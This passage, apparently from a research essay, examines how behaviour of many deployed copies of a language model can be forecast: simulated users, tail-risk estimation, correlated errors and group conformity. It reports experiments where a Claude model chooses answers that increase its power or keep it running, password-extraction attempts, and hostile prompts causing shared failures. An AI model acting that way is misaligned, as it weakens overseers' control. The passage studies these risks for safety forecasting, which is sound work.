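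The medical example depends on a kind of request that models seem to underproduce. *ALMA* (2024), a project that had a language model write training prompts from a few thousand examples, found that the results leaned towards common requests, such as planning a three-day trip to Seattle, and included too few long, specialised ones, such as medical questions with detailed symptoms and lab results. A model that estimated its traffic from a sample like this would underestimate both the share of medical requests and the amount of bad medical advice.

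*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compared model-written requests with real ones for a chatbot at a Warsaw university faculty. A Google tool generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents, and 89 students supplied 322 questions they had recently needed answered. Class schedules made up 27.0% of the students' questions but 8.3% of the generated ones, while internships made up 2.2% of the students' questions and 9.7% of the generated ones. The academic calendar accounted for 7.5% of the students' questions and none of the generated ones. Generating more questions didn't make the set more like the students' questions, because the tool went on to cover more documents while the students kept returning to the same few.

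The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, since the tool's task was to write questions about documents, not to guess what students want. But developers do use such questions in place of real ones, and totals based on them can be badly wrong. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) reports on a deployed system that finds articles in answer to users' queries. More than 90% of generated queries seemed to need an extra processing step by a language model, compared with 27.8% of real users' queries to the same system.

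A policy can respond to how people ask as well as to what they want, so knowing what they want would not be enough either. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) had 24 models play the user in coding and writing tasks. They told each model the real user's goal and measured how much the simulated users' behaviour differed from that of real users, on a scale where 0 means no difference. Two groups of real people with similar goals differed by 0.03 on coding and 0.02 on writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest of the general-purpose models, differed from real users by 0.25 on coding and 0.47 on writing.

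Part of the difference is that simulated users are too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that 29.0% of real customers' messages were short and 15.3% were polite, compared with 1.0% and 49.0% of GPT-4o's. An AI agent completed 63.6% of its tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. A copy that imagined its own users in this way would expect too many of its conversations to go well.

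In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model to be a good assistant makes it worse at imitating users, because it learns to write complete, orderly text, while people leave things out and add them later. In their tests, better assistants were worse at imitating users. They got better results by training a small model on the users' side of real conversations from WildChat. When this model played the user, GPT-4o's success on coding and mathematics problems fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. The better imitation came from records of real users, not from anything an assistant already knew.

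The gap varies by model and by habit. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examines how people respond when an assistant takes a position on something they have said. Among those who replied, 20.5% pushed back after the assistant challenged them and 8.2% after it agreed. One GPT-based user simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases, but another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude reacted to the assistant's position much as people do.

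These experiments had models write requests or play users. Asking a model directly what share of its conversations are medical might work better, since it may have read published figures on how people use AI. But such figures go out of date and differ between products. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found that simple factual look-ups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot in six months of 2024. Requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6% there, and from 22.8% to 55.3% in WildChat over a longer period. The paper also found that WildChat overrepresents heavy users. And because a model's training ends before its release, no figure it read in training can describe its own traffic.

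A copy in use can also treat its own conversation as evidence. Suppose it initially thinks medical conversations are equally likely to make up 1% or 10% of traffic, and treats its own conversation as a random draw from that traffic. If the conversation is medical, the probability that the share is 10% rises from 0.5 to 0.91, and the copy should expect about 1,930 bad replies per million. If the conversation is about something else, the probability falls to 0.48, and the copy should expect about 1,150. Two copies in these different conversations would make different predictions, and both would be wrong, even though each knows the policy perfectly and reasons correctly.

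### The policy's influence on its own traffic

The model has to find out the context distribution, but it also partly shapes it, because users come back, leave or change what they ask in response to what the model does. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Their example was a content recommender, which can change its users' tastes or drive them away, and so change the inputs it receives later.

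People may stop asking an assistant medical questions if it answers them badly. If the medical share of its traffic then fell from 10% to 1%, its bad medical replies would fall from about 2,090 to 299 per million conversations. This would be a sevenfold drop, even though the model would be no safer for anyone who asked.

The effect can also make a better model look worse. In *When Both Sides Adapt*, Li (2026) imagines an old model and a new one that each receive 100 routine writing requests. Both produce a usable draft 90% of the time, but the old model's drafts are mostly bland and the new model's are mostly excellent. Users give up after an unusable draft, return with another routine request after a bland one, and return with a difficult request after an excellent one. On difficult requests, the old model succeeds 30% of the time and the new one 70%.

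In the second round, the old model therefore receives 80 routine requests and 10 difficult ones, while the new model receives 10 routine requests and 80 difficult ones. The old model succeeds on 83.3% of its requests and the new model on 72.2%. The new model is at least as good on both kinds of request, but its success rate is lower because people trust it with harder work.

Li shows that a difference like this has two parts. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the formula becomes

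r₁ − r₀ = Σ μ₀(c) [π₁(a | c) − π₀(a | c)] + Σ [μ₁(c) − μ₀(c)] π₁(a | c).

The first sum is the effect of changing the policy while the requests stay the same, a gain of 4.4 percentage points. The second is the effect of the change in requests, a loss of 15.6 points. Together they make the drop of 11.1 points. A model with perfect knowledge of both policies and of the old traffic could calculate the first sum. To calculate the second, it would also have to know how people respond to good and bad drafts.

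Deployment simulation has the same limitation, because it places the new model in conversations that people had with the old one. OpenAI calls this a major concern, especially if users adapt to what a new model can do. The error of at most 2.5 for GPT-5.4 suggests that the effect was modest in that case, but GPT-5.4 was only a small change from GPT-5.2. Li points out that users who have learned not to ask an old model for something may not try it with a new one at first, so traffic in the first weeks after a release can be a poor guide to later traffic.

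Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 Bing Copilot users and found that their habits barely changed, with messages becoming only 6–10% more complex over a user's history. The changes across the whole population were about three times as large, mainly because new users differed from earlier ones. If this holds more widely, a policy influences its contexts more by affecting who starts using the model and who stays than by changing what each person asks. The study doesn't show how much the model's behaviour affected who joined or stayed, and rivals, prices and advertising surely matter too.

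A change of model can affect individuals more immediately. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) studied 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. It found that the variety of expressions each person used differed clearly between their last sessions with the old model and their first with the new one. These people chose to switch, so some of the difference may come from their curiosity about a new product rather than from GPT-4 itself.

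A model's behaviour can even affect whether its copies keep running. When OpenAI moved to retire GPT-4o, some of its users campaigned to keep it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted the reasons they gave in their posts. Some wrote about performance or users' rights, but many wrote about the relationship they had formed with the model over long use. A model that people grow attached to may stay in service longer than one they merely find useful, and its behaviour will then appear in more conversations.

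## The number of copies and the errors they share

A forecaster who knows the rate of an act can multiply it by the number of copies to get the expected total. For a rare and serious act, though, people mostly want to know whether it will happen at all. If each of n copies performs the act with probability p, and nothing links one copy to another, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

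With p at one in a million, this is 0.1% for a thousand runs and 63% for a million.

| Probability per run | 1,000 runs | 1 million runs | 1 billion runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 1% | almost 100% |

A copy could truthfully answer "I would almost never do that" for any of these rows, so its answer can't be used to predict whether the act will happen. To be useful for a million runs, a self-report would have to distinguish a probability of one in 10,000 from one in 100 million. Models did badly at much coarser distinctions in Blandfort and Pawar's tests.

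Such small probabilities seem to be common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without using tricks to get round their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

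Another model judged the replies, and the at-least-once formula applies to its mistakes too. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, then over 10,000 draws it would wrongly flag at least one reply for 63% of requests. But the same model also judged Olmo's replies, so unless it wrongly flagged Llama's much more often, its mistakes can explain only a small part of Llama's 74%.

### Forecasting from the highest probabilities

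Ordinary testing usually misses acts this rare. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance is about 10% by the formula. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them Anthropic researchers, developed a way to forecast such failures from tests in which none occurred.

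They begin with single queries. Instead of recording whether one reply went wrong, they estimate the query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that it produces the act. This can be informative even when every reply in the test was harmless. If query i has elicitation probability p_i and each query gets one reply, the chance of at least one occurrence is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n).

A few queries often supply most of this risk. Suppose 99,999 queries each have a probability of one in a billion and one query has a probability of 0.5. The 99,999 together add about 0.01%, and the other query raises the total to about 50%. The forecaster therefore needs to know how high the highest probabilities will be in a much larger set of queries. Jones and colleagues also found cases where no query had a high probability but many small probabilities added up.

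To find out, the researchers convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and rank the queries by score. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score often falls along a straight line when plotted against the score, among the highest scores. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

For the original probabilities, this means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p by the same factor. Suppose that one query in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves from −8 to −4, so the line predicts that one query in 10,000 will exceed 10⁻² and one in 100,000 will exceed 10⁻¹. We could therefore predict a query that gets a bad reply one time in ten from a test of 1,000 queries that produced no bad replies.

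Jones and colleagues tried this on machine-written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 for each. They mostly measured the probability that the model would write one fixed harmful sentence, because that takes far less computation than drawing many replies. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

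Another of their experiments more closely resembles copies working for different businesses. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave a Claude model multiple-choice questions in which one answer would, for example, increase its power or keep it running. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that answer were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 when no instructions in the test set had pushed the probability above 0.5, which is when a forecast is most needed.

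The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two distributions differ, and they point out that people who want to misuse a model may adapt their queries to it.

Later work shows that the forecast can fail even when the assumption holds. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used real prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat collection to measure the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They split the prompts at random, so the test and deployment sets came from the same distribution. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one case that they picked to illustrate a large error.

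They attribute part of the error to sampling noise, which affects every model in the same way. The scores may also curve away from the straight line, or deployment may include a dangerous kind of query that is too rare to appear in the test.

Forecasts get worse when there is a real difference between test and deployment. In an experiment where users try to get a small model to reveal a password, Schwarzer and Niekum tested only the mildest kind of attempt and forecast the results of the others, and the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also prove that, in a large enough deployment, the highest scores from two distributions can differ by any amount even if the distributions are very close by standard measures. A forecaster who knows the context distribution only roughly may therefore predict an ordinary rate well but misjudge the worst case.

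Their remedy is to train the model so that its highest scores follow the line. In the password experiment, this divided the squared error by about 60, and a gentler version divided it by 3.2 on the toxic prompts. An early attempt without safeguards improved the forecast but made the model more dangerous, raising the highest probability of a leak from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

Angell and colleagues improved a different part of the method, which measures how likely each query is to produce a harmful reply. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful replies common, drew replies from the altered model, and weighted each by how likely the original model was to write it. This estimates the original model's probability of giving any harmful reply, rather than one fixed sentence, with a tenth to a twentieth of the usual number of draws.

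The researchers then reworded each request 25 times without trying to trick the model. One request asked about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. The estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was 5 × 10⁻¹² for the original wording and 1.5 × 10⁻³ for a rewording that used the word "belittle". Over a million runs, the original wording would almost certainly never produce a harmful answer, while the rewording would produce about 1,500.

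Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, calculate the probability of rare acts in stages. They estimate how often a reply passes a mild threshold, then how often replies that pass it also pass a stricter one, and multiply the results. For example, four stages with a probability of one in ten each give an overall probability of one in 10,000. They applied this method to excessively long and repetitive replies from twelve models, and found that the probabilities depended heavily on the distribution of prompts they used. They therefore offer their figures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often real users will see such replies.

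### When all the copies err together

The at-least-once formula treats each reply as an independent draw. If something affects many copies at once, the expected total can stay the same while the actual total becomes much harder to predict.

Suppose that a million copies each perform an act with probability 0.001, so that the expected total is 1,000. If they act independently, the chance variations largely cancel out. The standard deviation is about 32, and the total will almost certainly lie between 900 and 1,100. If the acts of any two copies have a correlation ρ, the variance of the total is

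n p(1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation becomes about 3,160.

Such a weak correlation matters because every pair of copies contributes to the variance, and a million copies form about 500 billion pairs. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for a single pair. When each copy has the same probability p of performing the act, both perform it with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). Here that is about eleven in a million, compared with one in a million for independent copies.

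A standard deviation three times the expected total means the total is usually well below 1,000 and occasionally far above it. This could happen, for example, if a developer changes the instructions of all the copies every week. In ten weeks out of eleven, no copy performs the act, and in the eleventh, a faulty instruction makes each copy perform it with probability 0.011. The weekly average is 1,000, but the total is either 0 or about 11,000, so a forecast of 1,000 is wrong every week.

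A shared cause can also make a rare act less likely to happen at all. If p averages one in a million but the whole risk falls in one week out of eleven, the chance that a million copies perform the act at least once in a given week is 9% instead of 63%, and a bad week brings about eleven occurrences. This clustering is more dangerous for harms like the bank run, which depend on many customers getting the same advice at once.

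Survey statisticians call the expression in square brackets the design effect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) explains that dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives an effective number of independent ones. A million copies with ρ = 0.01 are equivalent to about 100 independent copies. Adding more copies hardly raises the effective number, because it can never exceed 1/ρ.

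It is tempting to think that copies must be correlated because they have the same weights, but sharing a policy does not by itself have this effect. Two dice from one mould have the same odds, yet to someone who knows the odds, one throw reveals nothing about the other. Let R be the rate of the act given everything the copies have in common at a particular time, such as this week's instructions and this week's news. If the copies act independently once those circumstances are fixed, then

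ρ = Var(R) / [p(1 − p)].

When R never changes, ρ is zero. The policy determines how strongly the copies react to a shared circumstance, but the correlation also depends on how often such circumstances arise, which the policy does not specify.

Shared weights also matter when the forecaster is unsure of the odds, because an error in the estimate of p applies to every copy. A forecaster who takes p to be 0.001 when it is really 0.002 will predict half the true expected total, however many copies there are.

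A prompt can be the common cause of the copies' errors. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that one hostile prompt or unfamiliar situation can make all the agents built on one model fail together. This happened on a small scale when the session identifier led eighteen of forty copies to choose 60. An event such as a bank rumour can lead people to ask thousands of copies similar questions on the same day.

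Updates are another cause of shared errors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which examines how insurers could cover AI agents, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80% and notes that a flaw introduced by any of them could quickly reach every application built on its models. The week-to-week changes in misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues measured may partly reflect updates to shared instructions. Separately, copies might act together because they know they are alike.

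### How alike the outputs and errors are

Copies can give similar outputs without those outputs being correlated. When all forty copies answer 37, a forecaster who knows the question and the policy can predict the total exactly, so no variance remains. The total is harder to predict when the forecaster doesn't know which question the copies will face. The more uniformly they respond to any one question, the more the total depends on which question they get.

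*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured this uniformity by having models judge each item in a benchmark ten times. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between repeated judgments of an item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. If a million copies all received the same unknown item, ρ would be about this high, far above the 0.01 in the example. If each copy received its own independently drawn item, ρ would be zero.

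The same arithmetic limits what a developer can learn by running fresh copies. A thousand sessions with one wording of the worried saver's question measure the response to that wording precisely. But if real savers' wordings matter as much as the items in this benchmark did, the developer learns little more about how the model answers savers in general than one or two conversations would show.

A model's responses to the same request are often similar even when the request is open-ended. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users, with settings that encourage variety. They compared numerical representations of the responses' meaning on a scale where 1 means identical. For the 25 models they examined in detail, the average similarity between a model's responses to the same request exceeded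 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average between different models was 0.71 to 0.82, while responses paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Comparing these pairs with random ones exaggerates the effect, because two answers to the same request share a subject. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues compared answers that addressed the same request but expressed different ideas, and 20–32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8 (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026). Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

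Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% compared time to a river. People might do the same, but nobody has a reliable human figure. The researchers tried to collect one but suspected that most of the answers people sent in came from AI. They reduced the models' repetition by rewording the request, for instance by telling the model that it was a poet who avoids clichés. The most effective wordings lowered the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48% to about 35%. A developer who put such a wording into every copy's instructions would make the copies' answers more varied, but would also give the copies another circumstance in common.

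Shared mistakes matter more for harm than shared metaphors do. The evidence on them comes mainly from different models, but copies of one model are presumably at least as alike. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, similarly found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker ones from the same company.

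A vote among several models, a common remedy for errors, works less well when the models make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%.

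Mixing model families may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues paired 15 open models on true-or-false claims and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated across families (0.26) than within a family (0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the verdicts were read another way. The models' individual error rates accounted for about half of this overlap, and mixing families did not reliably lower those rates.

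Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got no interview. If every firm used copies of one model and those copies ranked applicants identically, every firm would interview the same quarter and the other 75% would get no interview.

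## Copies that respond to one another

In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, no model saw how the others had ranked the applicants. When copies do see what others have done, the group can settle on something that each copy would have rejected if asked alone. Sociologists studied this problem in human crowds long before language models existed.

### A riot that depends on one person

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. Each person has a *threshold*, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

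If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the person with a threshold of 0 still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a lone rioter, so the riot ends there. The change raises the average threshold from 49.50 to 49.51 and cuts the number of rioters from 100 to 1. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a single troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

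If F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is at or below x, and r(t) is the share rioting at time t, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

The riot stops growing when it reaches a share r for which F(r) = r. A forecaster needs the whole curve F, since two crowds with almost the same average threshold can end up at opposite extremes. Granovetter concludes that knowing everyone's preferences is usually necessary but not sufficient for explaining what a group does, so the forecaster also needs a model of how the preferences combine.

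Unlike the people in the square, copies all follow the same rule, but that rule can produce different thresholds when their surroundings differ. Suppose that 100 copies are each advising a different bank customer, and each searches the web to see what other assistants have been recommending. A copy whose customer has far more than the insured limit might advise leaving the bank whatever it finds. A copy whose customer has a small balance might do so only after finding dozens of reports of other assistants giving that advice. Each copy's threshold then depends on its customer, and a small change in one customer's balance could determine whether one customer or all 100 are advised to leave.

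The part of the policy that matters here is the *response function*, which gives the probability of an action for each state of what other copies have done. Granovetter's people have an abrupt response function, jumping from "never" to "always" at the threshold. Copies usually act with probabilities in between, and this can make a group easier to predict. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced the jump with a smooth curve,

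p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))),

where T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage of the group already rioting, and m sets how steep the curve is. With m = 0.2, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees one rioter joins with probability 0.45 in each round. The missing person with threshold 1 is then no great obstacle, and the extreme sensitivity to one member largely disappears. The same randomness can also start a riot in a crowd that has too few instigators, because sooner or later somebody joins by chance. Both effects become stronger in larger groups.

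### Copies that have to agree on a word

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of group size in language models. In it, copies of a model play the *naming game*, which researchers have long used to study how people arrive at a shared convention. Each turn, two randomly chosen copies simultaneously pick one of two words. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. A copy remembers its last five turns, including both players' words and the points. Its instructions describe a two-player game and do not mention a larger group.

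The researchers used eleven word pairs on which models are prone to social bias, such as {man, woman} and {straight, gay}. They tested four models that are now fairly old: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which they call Qwen. Each group consisted of copies of a single model.

Each model has an individual and a collective leaning for each word pair. The individual leaning is the probability that a copy with an empty memory picks a given word on its first turn. The collective leaning is the share of 1,000 runs in which the whole group settles on that word. In groups of 24, the two often differed. Some groups exaggerated their members' leaning. Llama copies preferred "Mexican" to "American", and their groups settled on "Mexican" more often than that preference would suggest. Other groups developed a leaning that their members lacked. GPT-4o copies were neutral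 between "White" and "African" on their first turn, but their groups favoured "African". Some groups reversed their members' leaning, as when Llama copies preferred "straight" to "gay" but their groups settled on "gay".

Models that look alike when tested alone can also behave differently in groups. Copies of all four models started with nearly the same preference between "her" and "his". Groups of Qwen and Phi copies then converged on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama copies converged on "his".

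In the standard theory of the naming game, each player has a fixed preference, so the theory can explain only the exaggeration of an existing leaning. A new or reversed leaning can arise only if a player's preference changes with what it remembers, as the language models' preferences did.

Flint and colleagues call these results "collective misalignment", using the term for a mismatch between a group and its members rather than a conflict with human values. The game is also very simple. When they let copies add a short reason for each choice, groups still developed new leanings, which were stronger in larger groups, but they have not yet established whether reversals occur in that version.

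### How size changes the result

The reversal in Llama appeared only in groups of six or more. Smaller groups settled more often on "straight", the word the copies preferred individually. For every model and word pair, larger groups were more likely to settle on one particular word, until the result became certain. GPT-4o groups chose "African" over "White" in 63%, 72%, 98% and 100% of runs at four increasing group sizes. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two copies, for Llama with {short, tall}, to about 10,000, for Qwen with {Black, White}.

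In a small group, luck in the first few turns strongly affects the outcome. A word that gets ahead early soon fills every copy's memory, and because the first choices are made with empty memories, the group tends to settle on the word each copy favors on its own. In a large group, the early luck averages out. Most copies then spend many turns with both words in memory, and how they respond to that mixture determines which word the group settles on.

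In a simplified game where copies remember only one turn, the same policy can give opposite results. Suppose a copy with an empty memory picks word A with probability 0.7. After a match it repeats the word, and after a mismatch it picks A with probability 0.4.

When two such copies play only each other, they match on A in the first turn with probability 0.49 and on B with probability 0.09. In the remaining 42% of cases, they keep trying until they match. They settle on A in about 31% of those cases, because in each further turn they match on A with probability 0.16 and on B with probability 0.36. Overall, the pair settles on A about 62% of the time.

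Now put the copies in a very large group where everyone gets a new partner each turn. If a share x picks A in one turn, the share in the next turn is

x² + 0.4 × 2x(1 − x).

The first part comes from copies that have just matched on A, and the second from copies that have just had a mismatch. The share picking A starts at 0.70, falls to 0.66, 0.61, 0.57, 0.52 and 0.47, and continues towards zero. The large group always settles on B, even though every copy in it began with a clear preference for A.

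### The equation for large groups

The real game has more memory states, but the calculation has the same form. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the derivation in full. Call each possible content of a copy's memory a state, and let x_k be the share of copies in state k. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

The left side is the rate at which the share of copies in state k changes. The term −x_k accounts for copies that leave the state when they play another turn, and the double sum accounts for copies that arrive. A copy in state i meets a copy in state j with probability x_i x_j, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that the first copy ends the turn in state k.

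P depends on the model's policy. Let q(i) be the probability that a copy in state i picks the first word. If two copies are in states i and j, they both pick the first word with probability q(i)q(j). In that case, the first copy adds the match to its memory and drops the oldest turn. The other three combinations of words work the same way.

This is a *mean-field calculation*, in which each copy responds to the average state of the group rather than to particular neighbours. It is exact only for an infinitely large group, but the simulated groups matched it closely above a certain size.

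The group stops changing when the arrivals and departures balance for every state. In most cases this happens when every memory contains only the same word. Such an agreement lasts only if it is stable, meaning that a few copies with other memories would return to it. For Llama with {straight, gay}, agreement on "gay" is stable, but a few copies with other memories would be enough to end agreement on "straight". For GPT-4o, both agreements are stable for all eleven word pairs, and the group's starting state determines which one it reaches. In that case the first-turn preference matters, because it sets the group's initial direction. For Llama with {less, more}, neither agreement is stable, and large groups never settle.

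### What the first turn concealed

The researchers' method suggests that evaluating a single agent can reveal unwanted results among its copies. Quadir, however, writing for City St George's, University of London, where two of the researchers work, states that a model aligned on its own may produce such results and that "no amount of single-agent evaluation will reveal it".

To simulate groups of up to a million copies, they did not run a million copies. They gave the model every possible memory and recorded the probability of each word. A turn has four possible outcomes, since each player picks one of two words, so the number of memories of up to five turns is

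1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365.

They then simulated the groups by looking up probabilities in this table. Each entry describes one copy choosing one word with no group present, yet the table was enough to predict the exaggerated, new and reversed leanings, and the group size at which each result became certain.

Flint and colleagues also checked the table against the models themselves. For Phi-4 with a memory of three turns, they generated 1,000 ordinary replies in each of 64 states. The frequencies differed significantly from the table in four states, about as many as chance would produce, and the differences were small. Three further tests with groups of live copies gave results close to those of the simulated groups. These tests had only 20 or 50 live runs for each group size, so they could have missed small discrepancies.

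The individual leaning was misleading because it was the policy's value in only one of the 1,365 states, the empty memory. A developer, or the model itself, would most naturally consider the question in that state. If a copy is asked which of two words it prefers, an honest and accurate answer describes only its first turn. This result partly supports the simple argument with which this inquiry began. Knowing what a copy does in each context can be enough to forecast a group of copies that influence one another, provided that the contexts include those the group creates and that the forecaster knows which copies meet.

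The hard part is getting the whole table. With ten words instead of two, there would be more than ten billion possible memories, and ordinary conversations vary far more than that. A forecaster would have to estimate most of the entries. How much the errors in those estimates grow as copies respond to one another is a separate question.

### Following the majority

In the naming game, each copy knows only about its own partners. If a copy can see everyone's choice, its response function is much simpler. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave copies two meaningless options and assigned each copy one at random. They then picked one copy at a time, showed it the current choices of all the others and asked it to choose again. The copies had no memory and no instruction to agree.

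Let m be the difference between the numbers of copies holding the first and second options, divided by the size of the group. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 is an even split. For nearly every model, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1].

The number β, which the researchers call the *majority force*, measures how strongly a copy follows the majority. With β = 0, a copy chooses by coin toss. With β = 3, if a copy sees 60% of the others holding an option, it chooses that option about 77% of the time, so a small majority tends to grow. Below β = 1, no lasting majority forms. For the whole group to agree within a reasonable time, β must be above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 copies and 3.5 for 1,000.

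For most models, β fell as the group grew, so full agreement was possible only in groups of up to about 30 copies for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could still agree at 1,000, the largest size tested. Öz (2026) reports in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that De Marzo regards such agreement as a basic ingredient of cooperation, not as evidence that copies can work together on complex tasks.

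Larger groups settle less reliably here, the opposite of what happened in the naming game. A naming-game copy has the same five-turn memory in a group of ten as in a group of 10,000, so its response function does not change. But a copy that reads everybody's choice has a longer list in its context when the group is larger, and it responds less strongly to the majority. A forecaster who measured β in groups of 30 and assumed the same value for groups of 1,000 would wrongly predict that the larger groups reach agreement.

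Most real questions are not meaningless, and a model usually leans one way before it hears from anyone. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, and added a term h for this lean:

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

If the majority force is strong enough and the lean weak enough, a group can remain stuck on the option its members would otherwise reject. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, a copy facing an even split chooses the first option 60% of the time. A large group that starts with 41% support for that option will climb to about 99%, but one that starts with 39% will sink to about 3%. The *tipping point*, the starting state at which a small change sends the group to a different final outcome, is 40% support.

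The experimental results largely fit this pattern. Groups of 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved to the first. When 90% of the copies started with the second, almost every group stayed there. Gemma favored renewable energy over fossil fuels so strongly that groups moved to renewable energy from any starting point. Just over 60% of the opinion pairs tested with Gemma fell in the range where a group can get stuck, as did about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for ChatGPT.

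A temporary push can therefore have a permanent effect. The researchers added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50 Gemma copies, waited for the group to move to the other side of the first question, and then removed the 35 agents. The group kept its new opinion. No copy remembered the agents, but each could see the majority they had created. Someone who inspected the copies afterwards and fully knew their policy could not work out from that alone why the group held its view.

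In both studies, researchers measured how single copies respond to a given majority and used the result to predict the group's behaviour. In the second study, the predicted tipping points were close to the observed ones on average. This is further evidence that a group's behaviour can be predicted from the policy, provided that researchers measure how the policy responds to other copies' choices.

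### Copying what is on the page

Those experiments controlled exactly what each copy saw. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) examines a case that nobody designed. In June 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI found a small public wiki they could edit and left notes there for one another. Most were active for only a couple of hours, and none remembered anything afterwards.

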